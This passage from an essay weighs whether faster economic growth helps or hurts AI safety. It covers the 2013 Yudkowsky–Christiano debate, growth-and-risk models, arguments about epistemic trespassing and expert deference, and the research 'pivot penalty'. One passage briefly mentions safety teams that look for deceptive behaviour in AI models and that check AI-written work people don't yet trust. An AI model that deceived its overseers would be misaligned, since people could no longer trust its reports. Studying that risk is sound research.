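Christiano also guessed that if Yudkowsky's story were true, a year in which the economy was 1% more productive would make the future about 0.002% worse. Multiplying by a 1% chance that the story is true gives an expected harm of 0.00002%. He expected the benefit from a lower risk of war alone to be several orders of magnitude larger.

He argued for growth on the grounds that it speeds up what people are trying to do more than it speeds up what goes wrong. Growth helps people build schools, improve governments and do research. It doesn't make asteroids arrive sooner or people age faster, and he thought it brought forward wars and accidents by less than it brought forward progress. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a terrible war every year, whatever the economy does. If a technology is 40 years away, the chance of such a war before it arrives is about 33%. If growth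 means the technology arrives in 30 years instead, the chance falls to 26%.

Yudkowsky accepted that a war could matter more than a slight increase in parallel AI research, but he doubted that somewhat slower growth leads to world wars. He asked for a specific example of growth making a good AI outcome more likely. Christiano suggested that someone deciding whether to run a dangerous AI might correctly choose to wait, because better education and public debate had made good decisions more common. Yudkowsky replied that growth would just make that decision come sooner, after less serial thought.

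He then asked readers to imagine that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, because the previous century's progress had taken ten fewer years. Would it be better or worse prepared for AI? This is a more precise question than whether today's world would be wiser if it were poorer, which is misleading because the answer is probably no. Christiano could say that the faster world would have had ten fewer years in which a war might break out, and Yudkowsky that it would have had ten fewer years of thought. Both effects seem real, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure them against each other.

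Yudkowsky and Christiano could hardly agree about growth without resolving a deeper disagreement about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky took seriously a "local FOOM", an intelligence explosion inside a single project that leaves the rest of the world behind. In that case, almost everything would depend on what the project knew at the time. Christiano gave a very fast version a small probability and thought many institutions would influence the outcome, so anything that improved institutions in general would help. Yudkowsky suggested setting this older dispute aside because they were unlikely to resolve it in a comment thread.

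### What do the economic models add?

Economists have since built formal models of growth and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, presents an early one. He assumed that people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, so they become willing to give up more of it for safety. In his model, risk rises at first as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as society spends more on protection. Faster growth gets the world through the dangerous period sooner and reduces the total risk.

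A user called riceissa compared this model with the 2013 arguments and noted that its graphs covered hundreds of years, with faster growth seeming to make extinction more likely over the first hundred. People who worry about AI usually expect the outcome to be decided within 20 to 100 years, so the benefits of faster growth might come too late for them. Riceissa also asked what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. In the model, the yearly risk would apparently stay the same, but riceissa expected it to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies.

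Aschenbrenner later worked on the question with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford. Their 2024 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives two reasons to think that speeding up all technologies equally would reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk per year in the short run. Doing so shortens the time the world spends at each level of technology, and it brings forward a future in which richer people pay more for safety.

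The effect of spending less time at each level is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the yearly risk at some level of technology, and let *v* be the number of levels the world passes through each year. The world spends 1/*v* years at each level, so:

Risk at one level ≈ *h*/*v*

If *v* doubles and *h* stays the same, the risk at every level halves. Nuclear arsenals are an example of this "state risk", since someone might use them in any year that they exist. Stopping growth would not remove the danger. The calculation assumes that the world eventually reaches a level where the risk is close to zero, because otherwise a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed.

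The risk of developing something new is different. If each dangerous experiment has the same chance of ending in disaster whenever people run it, running the experiments earlier doesn't change the total risk, unless people would otherwise never have run them. Riceissa compared the two kinds of risk to getting wet in the rain. Someone crossing a street in falling rain stays drier by running. If the drops hung motionless in the air, that person would get just as wet running as walking.

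2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the paper's discussion of the case that matters most for AI. If this "transition risk" rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes it worse. Suppose the world must pass through 100 levels of technology before it is safe, and existing technologies create a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. At a speed of one level a year, new experiments add another 0.025% a year, and this added risk rises with the square of the speed.

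| Levels per year | Years needed | Risk from existing technology | Risk from new experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 25 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

The numbers are invented, and adding yearly risks slightly overstates the total. Two levels a year is the safest speed here. Stopping would be worse than any speed in the table, because the 0.1% would keep accumulating for ever. More generally, according to the abstract of a later version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

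None of this refutes Yudkowsky. He thought growth would help the builders of unfriendly AI more than the theorists, and a model in which all sectors accelerate equally rules that out by assumption. In the later paper's terms, he was claiming that AI has a large transition risk that rises with speed because the theory falls further behind. But the models do make it harder to assume that stagnation is safe, and they give a reason to think the best speed for AI could be quite different from the best speed for everything else.

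Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, had a more basic objection to Aschenbrenner's original model. A commenter quotes him in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* as saying that countries, however rich, can spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will conquer them or gain an advantage. Countries that had solved such problems and understood the risks could have both high consumption and very little existential risk, but getting richer may not make other countries safer. This matters for AI because companies and governments often justify speed by pointing to competitors. A wealthy company can value safety highly and still think it can't slow down unless its competitors do too.

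Yudkowsky had asked whether growth would speed up AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asked when society should accept an existential risk from AI in return for the growth it could bring, and when it should stop.

A simple calculation shows what such a decision depends on. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but creates a yearly risk of extinction *δ*. If *u*(*c*) is the value people get from a year of life at consumption *c*, then expected welfare after using AI for *T* years is:

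e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*)

Using it a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

*g*/*δ* > *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Suppose it is worth six today. If the value of consumption grows logarithmically, they should continue for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c* with consumption starting at 1, they should stop after about four and a half years, when the chance of extinction has reached about 4%.

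Both answers come from the same growth rate and the same yearly risk. They differ only because of the assumption about how much people enjoy being richer, which economists find hard to measure and AI safety researchers rarely study. But the calculation is about whether to use AI, so it does little to help a researcher decide whether to support faster housebuilding.

### Do the premises of 2013 still hold?

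In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined theorists working out how to make AI friendly before anyone had built a powerful one. By 2026 researchers have powerful systems to study, and much safety work consists of experiments on them. One team can look for deceptive behaviour in a model while another studies its internal workings. AI systems can also write code and help run these experiments, and an organisation with enough computers can use many copies at once. This work is far easier to do in parallel than proving theorems about self-modifying agents. It also benefits from computing power, which Yudkowsky expected to mainly help unfriendly AI.

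Automation doesn't make the serial part disappear, however. If a fraction *s* of a project is serial and *N* workers share the rest equally, then:

Speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 20% of a project has to be done in sequence, a hundred workers make it 4.8 times faster, and even a million can't make it more than five times faster. In safety research, this serial part might include deciding which experiments are worth running, waiting for results before designing the next ones, and checking work done by AI systems that people don't yet trust. If only 5% of the work on making AI more capable is serial, a hundred workers make that work about 17 times faster.

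So Yudkowsky could be right that safety work is more serial than the rest of AI research even if he is wrong that it is mostly serial. The percentages here are guesses and would probably be hard to measure well. Successful automated safety research would be good evidence against his premise only if it sped up safety work more than similar tools sped up the rest of AI research.

His other premise, that general growth is an important influence on the speed of AI, looks weaker than it did. An extra percentage point of growth every year for ten years makes the economy about 10% larger. If spending on AI is also 10% higher as a result, and that spending is doubling every year for other reasons, the extra growth brings AI forward by less than eight weeks. When investors can move that much money into one industry, their decisions matter much more than whether the whole economy grows at 2% or 3%.

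People who want more time for safety research can also try to slow AI itself. They can support ControlAI's campaign for binding regulation, for example, without opposing cheaper housing or better medicine. Even in 2013, slowing the whole economy would have been a very indirect way to gain time, as Yudkowsky recognised. By 2026, a researcher can consistently support both limits on the most capable AI systems and faster growth everywhere else.

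General economic growth could still matter through politics. One reader in 2013 expected people in a slump to take more technological risks to restore growth and to listen less to calls for caution. If so, a recession might make it harder to pass AI regulation, and supporters of slower AI development would have a reason to want a healthy economy. This is a plausible guess about voters, but the 2013 discussion contains no evidence for it.

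### Whose decisions could have changed?

Few people in the 2013 discussion had a decision that depended on their view of economic growth. Yudkowsky had to decide whether to publish his ideas for raising growth, which he expected to have almost no influence either way, and whether to join groups working on it. Most theorists had no such choice, so they had even less reason to study growth for the sake of AI safety.

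The question mattered more to funders and campaigners who worked on growth. A foundation that accepted Yudkowsky's argument might have avoided grants to speed up computing or scientific research. It could still have supported growth in the poorest countries because, as one reader pointed out, they contribute very little to research. The same reader said that voters may have to take a position, because they can't choose a candidate's AI policy without also choosing the candidate's economic policy. But a vote rarely depends on whether growth makes an AI disaster slightly more or less likely.

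Before the debate, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai both thought it obvious that faster growth reduced the chance of friendly AI. Wei Dai read the comments on LessWrong and on Facebook, where Shulman had given his opinion, and decided that he hadn't thought about the question enough and should perhaps be less certain. Yudkowsky also began to question his conclusion, though he didn't reject it. Neither mentioned a decision he would now make differently, but greater doubt did weaken Yudkowsky's reason for keeping his idea about robotic cars to himself.

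Christiano said he had gained a more precise idea of what Yudkowsky thought was likely. That may have been more useful to them than an answer about growth, since they disagreed about how AI would develop and both based their research plans on such views.

A side discussion was closer to the decisions theorists had to make, and they could act on its advice without deciding whether economic growth was good or bad. Wei Dai argued that they should work on giving an AI the right goals before working on stable self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had put first. Getting the goals right seemed harder to Dai, so that work needed to start sooner. It was also certain to be necessary, while an AI that redesigned itself only a few times might not need a general theory of self-improvement. Dai also thought research on goals was less likely to help anyone build an unfriendly AI.

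## How far can people be trusted outside their own field?

Yudkowsky is not a professional economist, yet he tentatively concluded that economic growth was bad for the world's chances. Epiphany's argument from competence was that people in this position may well be wrong and know too little to notice. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) develops the same worry in much more detail. Ballantyne, a philosopher who studies knowledge and expertise, says that people trespass when they are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not.

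One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers' studies did not find these benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Companies that made vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign to promote the vitamin and made fortunes selling them. An unknown chemist with the same opinion would have done much less damage, because the public would have had less reason to listen.

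### Ballantyne's argument

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university subject. An expert in a field needs enough evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. But people who lack the evidence or the skill can reach the right answer only by luck.

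People who realise that a question calls for evidence or skills they don't have should become less confident in their answer, unless they can explain why the gap doesn't matter. They can still think about the question. Ballantyne considers investigating another field perfectly reasonable, and often better than adopting opinions about it.

Pauling had clearly left chemistry for medicine, but trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, which needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires knowledge of fossils, rocks, climate and oceans. Philosophers once treated free will as a question they could answer by analysing concepts, but neuroscientists and psychologists now have evidence that bears on it. A philosopher who gives the same confident answer as in 1975 may now be trespassing, even while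 working on the same question.

Ballantyne thinks this is common, because few researchers learn enough of the relevant science to judge it for themselves, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did. Ballantyne considers three defences that researchers who haven't done this might offer.

People who make claims outside their own field might defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing useful to contribute. Ballantyne uses this defence himself when he dismisses astrology. But outsiders are often too quick to dismiss a field, and many philosophers have told him that a well-known problem in his own speciality was a waste of time.

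Experts who judge a question outside their field might say that evidence from their own field already settles it. This can be a good defence, just as a mechanic who has run one reliable test on an engine doesn't need to run a slower one. But if anyone had conclusive evidence about a hybridized question, one that spans several fields, experts from those fields would probably not still be arguing about it.

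Or they might say that their skills carry over. Ballantyne expects this to be one of the most common defences, and he answers it with psychological research. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired air guns at a target under water. The boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust when the experimenters changed the depth. Their knowledge carried over, but hardly anything about the task had changed except the depth. In Brazil, children who sold corn and peanuts in the street could do calculations while trading that they couldn't do on paper at school.

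People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One who answered 36 said the problem was easy because he only had to add. A decision theorist used to perfectly rational agents could make a similar mistake about voters.

Many of these experiments tested children, so they are weak evidence about experienced researchers. In a more relevant study, professional historians and high-school students used conflicting documents to explain a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but the other historians still did better than the students. These historians checked who had written each document and why, as historians of any period learn to do. This suggests that an expert's judgment loses some, but not all,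 of its value in a nearby field.

People who work outside their own field may not realise how much less useful their expertise is there. Judging whether an answer is correct often takes the same knowledge as finding it, so people who lack that knowledge can't easily see their mistakes. Pauling was used to being right about difficult scientific questions, and being wrong about vitamin C may have felt the same to him.

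Ballantyne also suspects that we can't answer most important questions without trespassing, so he looks for ways to do it more safely. One is to ask a colleague from the other field to test the answer, and another is to make a conditional claim. A theorist can say, "If economists are right that growth increases spending on research, then it will probably bring powerful AI forward," without claiming to know whether the economists are right.

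### What do outsiders contribute?

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith objected to Ballantyne's argument that communities of experts usually decide for themselves who belongs, and may claim a subject without having much expertise in it. He called this "epistemic squatting". One of his examples is a school of macroeconomists who, in his view, spent decades citing one another's unrealistic models and then gave very bad advice during the 2008 financial crisis. He also questioned whether the biologist Richard Dawkins, another of Ballantyne's examples, was still trespassing when he wrote about religion, since religion had been his main subject for at least a decade.

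Smith's examples show that credentials are an imperfect test, but not that outsiders are usually better judges. He says himself that scholars in neighbouring fields did most of the work of exposing his squatters, and Paul Krugman, who criticised the macroeconomists, is an economist.

Fields also overlap more than the word "trespassing" suggests. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone-marrow transplant, but the patient's haematologist knows that the patient can't absorb enough food to survive one. The haematologist can reasonably reject the recommendation without knowing as much about cancer. In a case like this, it matters whether someone knows enough about the point in dispute. An AI safety researcher who has spent years studying how companies use computing power may know enough to correct an economist on that subject, but not on inflation.

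Smith also thought Ballantyne had neglected the benefits of trespassing. Smith quotes work by Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier, who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough for people to wear. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other groups than for itself. Smith credits the journalist Zeynep Tufekci with probably helping to save many lives by arguing for masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when public health authorities were advising against them.

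The roofers only suggested ideas, which someone else could test before anyone relied on them, so Ballantyne has no reason to object. Tufekci, by contrast, reached a conclusion that experts rejected, and she was right. But Smith chose cases in which outsiders succeeded, just as Ballantyne chose cases in which they failed. Smith acknowledged that many other outsiders spread dangerous nonsense about the virus. Neither he nor Ballantyne counted how often outsiders who contradict experts turn out to be right.

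The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts who speak outside their field should say so if listeners might otherwise take them for experts on the subject. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo has pointed out that some cases cause little alarm, such as when an uncle who is an engineer complains about the government. The uncle doesn't expect his engineering to persuade anyone, but a well-known AI researcher who signs a letter about vaccines as "Professor" is asking for more trust.

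Satta (2022) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* that a warning is not enough in court. He describes Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face during an escape attempt in 1988. Prosecutors charged Weeks with attempted murder, which required an act that could have killed the guard. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but the court accepted a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon as "experts on HIV", and both testified that Weeks could have infected the guard. A specialist who ran HIV research disagreed. The jury convicted Weeks, and three higher courts upheld the verdict.

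Satta concludes that expert witnesses should make no claims that would require expertise they lack. An AI safety researcher who mentions rent control on a podcast can do much less harm than an expert witness, so Gerken's rule, which takes one sentence to follow, seems sufficient there. Whether the remark also reduces public support for AI safety is a separate question.

### Is everyone trespassing on AI risk?

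Estimating the chance that AI will cause a disaster requires knowledge from several fields. Machine-learning researchers know how companies train models and how those models behave in tests. But the danger also depends on how quickly companies will put the models to use, whether governments will restrict them, whether criminals can steal them, and what goals a system far more capable than people would pursue. Economists, political scientists, security specialists and philosophers each know something about one of these factors, but nobody is an expert on the whole question.

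By Ballantyne's standard, almost everyone who gives a confident probability of an AI disaster is trespassing, including people who are confident there won't be one. An engineer who dismisses the danger because current models make silly mistakes is also forecasting what companies and governments will do. An economist who expects AI to resemble electricity is assuming something about what AI systems will be able to do.

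The argument about growth had the same problem. An economist could probably judge better than Yudkowsky how a slightly larger economy would affect work on AI, but would be outside their own field when judging whether a safe AI needs a theory of stable goals.

This changes what Epiphany's argument from competence implies. If researchers need some economics to judge AI risk properly, they become more reliable by learning the relevant parts or working with someone who knows them, not by avoiding the subject. So the argument supports studying some subjects outside one's speciality and having fewer opinions about the rest.

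### How much better are the specialists?

Judging questions outside one's own field is less of a problem where the specialists are not very reliable either. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He typically asked how likely something was to increase, decrease or stay about the same. They answered questions both inside and outside their specialities, so he could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders.

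The specialists were hardly more accurate than the outsiders. Neither group did much better than chance, and simple statistical rules outperformed both. But university students who had read only short briefings did worse than the professionals. Knowledge seems to have helped up to roughly the level of someone who follows the news closely, and very little after that.

An AI safety researcher who reads widely about a foreign election may predict the result about as well as a specialist in that country. But this is because the specialists predict badly, so both should be less confident. Tetlock's outsiders were also professional analysts, so their results are weak evidence about how well a mathematician who has read a few articles would do.

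The findings may not apply to other subjects either. Political forecasters often wait years to find out whether they were right, and can usually find an excuse if they weren't, whereas medical researchers can test their claims in a trial. Disagreeing with most doctors about vitamin C is therefore much harder to justify than disagreeing with most commentators about the next election.

Tetlock also found that people who drew on many different ideas forecast better than people who explained most things with one big theory. The second group did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. That could be a problem for people who have organised their lives around one cause and come to see all political events through it. In later tournaments, teams of forecasters were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, which supports Ballantyne's advice to work with other people.

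### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's opinions about monetary policy are a good test of these arguments because he explained in detail why he trusted them. In the 2013 discussion about growth, he said he kept telling people about the economist Scott Sumner and "market monetarism". Market monetarists think that total spending in the economy and investors' expectations of it are a better guide than interest rates to whether a central bank is creating enough money. When the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and created huge amounts of money, many people feared hyperinflation, but the market monetarists correctly expected inflation to stay lower than usual. Yudkowsky thought this knowledge could save people from some very strange expectations, though he didn't think it would let them beat the stock market.

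Yudkowsky had also criticised Japan's central bank in a footnote to a paper about the intelligence explosion. He needed to estimate how fast a fully developed economy grows, and left out Japan because its monetary policy was "utterly deranged". In his view, the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. A friend he calls John read the draft and asked how he could claim to know this. Japan also had an ageing population, few women in paid work and a lot of regulation, any of which might have slowed its growth. John had seen Yudkowsky confidently contradict experts before and be badly wrong, including about the causes of obesity.

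Yudkowsky didn't need to win this argument for the paper. He could have left Japan out on the grounds that economists disagreed about why it had grown so slowly. The stronger claim added a risk of error without improving the estimate.

Yudkowsky (2017) defended it in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, starting with the stock market. If a company's shares are clearly too cheap, anyone who notices can make money by buying them, which raises the price. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for such mistakes, so an amateur who thinks they have found one is probably wrong. In the same way, a real $20 note would not stay on the floor of a busy railway station for several hours, because someone would pick it up.

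By contrast, only the Bank of Japan could change its policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy improved. Investors who thought the policy was bad couldn't profit from their opinion, because share prices already reflected it, and they couldn't correct the policy by trading. A mistake could therefore last for years even if many experts had noticed it.

This helps identify where expert institutions are likely to go wrong. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson agreed that outside criticism is more plausible when bad incentives stop insiders from acting on what they know. But the argument shows only that the bank could have been making a large mistake, not that it was or that a particular outsider could tell. Yudkowsky himself said it would not have been surprising if the bank had been competent.

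Less than a month after Yudkowsky's exchange with John, the Bank of Japan got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, Japan's inflation-adjusted GDP immediately grew by 2.3%, after trending downwards. This looked like proof, and he concluded that a lack of money had been holding the economy back.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared this with official figures and found that Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop caused by the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. Growth of 2% would have been a striking recovery after years of shrinking output, but it is unremarkable in an economy that was already growing.

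The inflation figures don't support Yudkowsky much either. The bank wanted inflation of 2%, but Japan had no substantial, lasting rise in prices until 2022. Inflation jumped briefly in April 2014, but Barnett attributes that almost entirely to an increase in sales tax.

None of this proves that the old policy was right. Barnett didn't think the Bank of Japan was wrong to create more money, and he knew of no strong disagreement with Sumner. A market monetarist could say that prices stayed flat because the bank still hadn't done enough. That may be true, but then Japan never really tried the policy Yudkowsky wanted. His opinion of the bank is still plausible, but he can't count the results as confirmation.

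The mistake Barnett found was also elementary. Anyone could have caught it by looking up Japan's growth rate, without knowing any monetary theory. An economist who read the draft might well have noticed it, because people who know a subject often recognise a wrong number before they can say what is wrong with the argument. Aaronson, a computer scientist, accepted the Japanese example as a case in which an outsider had been right.

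### Choosing which experts to believe

Yudkowsky used the Japanese case to argue against "modest epistemology", his term for the view that people shouldn't expect to do better than established experts, since they may only be deluding themselves about their own abilities. The software developer Hal Finney proposed an extreme version, in which people follow the majority opinion on most questions unless there is a very good reason not to.

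Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of modesty in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, also published in 2017. He argued that people should usually give very little weight to the view they personally find most convincing and instead follow something like an idealised consensus of experts. On this view, a person's own opinion is one among many, and they have no good reason to trust it more just because it is theirs.

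Supporters of modesty can cite research on how badly people judge their own abilities. *Inadequacy and Modesty* quotes an effective altruist's summary of a study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning. People who scored in the bottom half on a test thought they had done better than about 60% of the others, while people in the top half guessed about 70%. The correct averages would be 25% and 75%. Feeling competent was therefore only weak evidence of being competent.

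Lewis's rule would not have required Yudkowsky to trust the Bank of Japan, because one institution does not represent all of economics. Yudkowsky later found that Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank's policy, and that Japanese governments had hinted that it should create more money. A modest person who surveyed economists might have reached the same conclusion, but with less confidence and without calling anyone deranged.

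This is partly because Yudkowsky got his criticism from an economist. He had read several who disagreed with one another and decided that Sumner was right, which is much easier than discovering something every economist has missed. He could follow their arguments, check their past predictions and see whether other specialists took them seriously, without being able to do the research himself. Satta assumes that someone who simply accepts another person's testimony isn't trespassing, because they aren't relying on their own judgment of the subject.

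But when experts disagree, an outsider must judge whom to believe. Past predictions are less helpful for this than they seem. Suppose eight bloggers each guess at random on three yes-or-no questions about the economy. Each has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, so there is about a 66% chance that at least one of them will. Readers will probably hear about that blogger and not the others. Before trusting someone who was right about hyperinflation, an outsider should find out how many other predictions that person made and how many were right.

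Outsiders also benefit from knowing how a field decides what its members can credibly claim. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, describe a survey by Dunning's laboratory on attitudes to vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. The people who dismissed scientists' conclusions mostly knew little about how scientific methods limit what scientists can claim, and thought scientists could say whatever they liked. The survey can't show that learning about the methods would have changed their minds. But someone who doesn't know what an economist has to do to publish a result will struggle to tell a respectable minority opinion from a crank's.

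AI safety researchers can't defer to other people's judgment on everything. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015, many people were working to make AI more capable but almost nobody was working on how to give it safe goals. Someone who assumed that academics would already be working on any useful problem would have ignored this one. Researchers also can't simply defer to the expert consensus on AI risk, because it isn't clear who the experts are.

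People who took AI risk seriously early on may now think they are good at seeing what experts miss. Their success is some evidence of good judgment about AI, which many of them had studied for years. It is much weaker evidence of good judgment about monetary policy or nutrition, where they have read less and made fewer predictions that anyone has checked. Yudkowsky, for example, was early to worry about AI but was wrong about obesity.

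## Does wider knowledge make for better research?

Learning about another field might help researchers even if they never offer an opinion on it. For example, a result from psychology could reveal a flaw in an experiment on AI models, or a method from economics could solve a problem that computer scientists have been unable to solve. But a computer scientist who spends a year on psychology loses a year of practice at computer science. People who study how science works have looked for both effects in millions of papers and patents.

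### How much does changing subject cost?

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. It found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had.

Reference lists provide the measure of distance. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, a working paper that came before the published study, counted how often each author had cited each journal over the previous three years, and how often the new paper cited each one. If *R* is the list of counts for the earlier work and *N* is the list for the new paper, then:

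Pivot = 1 − (*N* · *R*) / (‖*N*‖ × ‖*R*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds the products. The bottom corrects for the length of the lists, so only the mix of journals matters. The pivot is 0 if the new paper draws on exactly the same mix as the earlier work, and 1 if they share no journals.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cite journal A 80 times and journal B 60 times, and the new paper cites B six times and an economics journal eight times. The fraction is 360/(10 × 100), or 0.36, so the pivot is 0.64. This is only slightly above 0.60, the median for 2020 papers on subjects other than COVID-19.

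Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and papers with the largest 2.2% of the time. For patents, the figures were 8.0% and 3.8%.

To check whether the gap arises because weaker researchers change subject more often, the team compared each person's papers with their other work. The lowest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits, and the highest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point gap is about three quarters of the original gap, so differences between people explain only a minor part of the original.

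High-pivot papers were even rarer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% than among ordinary hits, so the chance of a breakthrough doesn't make large pivots a good gamble.

Reputation explains some of the penalty, because readers in a new field may not know the author. When the same person published several papers in the same journal, the penalty was about 28% smaller. But the penalty also appeared among people with little reason to care about academic fame. In their patents, inventors were 43% less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers than the lowest-pivot ones, and investors valued the highest-pivot patents 29% less.

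Researchers may choose to pivot when they have run out of ideas, so Hill and colleagues looked at events that pushed people into changing direction. When a journal retracted a paper, researchers who had cited it pivoted further than similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, or by 0.7 points if they had cited the retracted paper more than once. The pivot may not explain the whole fall, because someone who learns that a result is false may also lose months of work that depended on it.

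The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to AI safety, because an urgent new problem attracted people from every field. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it. Their median pivot was 0.82. Citations take years to accumulate, so the team judged these papers by how often their journals had published hits in the past. COVID-19 papers did better than others on average, but they too tended to do worse when the pivot was larger. The 45% with the largest pivots appeared in less successful journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with a median or smaller pivot.

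### How far should anyone trust the penalty?

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the working paper. According to Kao and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), the evaluator praised the paper's data and broad applicability but objected that the team might have neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the rewards of pivoting might come later, that journals might have changed what they prefer to publish, and that journals may be a poor guide to fields.

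Hill and colleagues had partly answered the last objection by repeating the analysis with broad fields in place of journals, which gave similar results. But the study follows papers, so it can't show whether someone who stays in a new field for ten years eventually recovers. Dashun Wang, a co-author, told Physics World in *Thinking of switching research fields?* that changing direction seems to be a disadvantage "at least initially".

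The objection about benefits is the most relevant to someone choosing a cause. A hit rate measures how likely a paper is to succeed, but not how much its success would matter. With a baseline of 5%, the comparison within individuals gives a low-pivot paper about a 7.1% chance of being a hit and a high-pivot paper about 3.2%. The pivot is still worthwhile if a hit in the new subject would do more than 2.2 times as much good as one in the old subject. John Baez could have been right to leave quantum gravity even if his first papers on complex systems did worse. The same calculation is much less favourable to an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is the most important problem and is considering a paper on economic growth.

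Citations are also a poor measure of what AI safety researchers want. A paper that persuades one company to change how it tests its models could be very valuable even if few people cite it, and a widely cited paper might make AI more dangerous.

According to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, an editorial in Nature responded to the study by arguing that institutions should encourage people to explore new fields. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) defended part of the penalty, arguing that a cell biologist who takes up linguistics should find it hard to contribute much without first learning its history and methods.

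### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that as a field grows, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. (He later worked on the pivot study, and is not the Charles Jones who modelled the risks and benefits of using AI.) Inventors can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, but those who learn a narrower subject will need to work in teams.

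His model treats the knowledge that an inventor must acquire as a product:

Knowledge to learn = breadth × depth

Depth is how much people already know about each part of the subject. If depth doubles and inventors can't study any more than before, each can cover only half as much of the subject.

US patents from 1975 to 1999 fit this account. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Solo inventors became less likely to change fields between patents, which Jones interpreted as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade. Their age at first invention also rose by about eight months a decade. In fields with more accumulated knowledge, teams were larger and solo inventors changed fields less often.

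The microprocessor shows why specialists need one another. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor developed its architecture but didn't really know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *against the burden of knowledge* disputes that this burden makes new ideas harder to find. Research now seems to produce less growth for the money, but this could be because scientific institutions waste resources, or because it has become harder to turn new ideas into products. Those explanations fit the fall in productivity, but they don't obviously explain why solo inventors stay in narrower fields.

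AI safety should have a lighter burden than older sciences because it is young. In 2013 a newcomer could read much of what anyone had written about friendly AI and still have time for economics. A newcomer in 2026 faces a far larger literature and has to learn machine learning to understand it. If Jones is right, AI safety researchers have to give up more every year to get a broad education.

### Familiar ideas in unusual combinations

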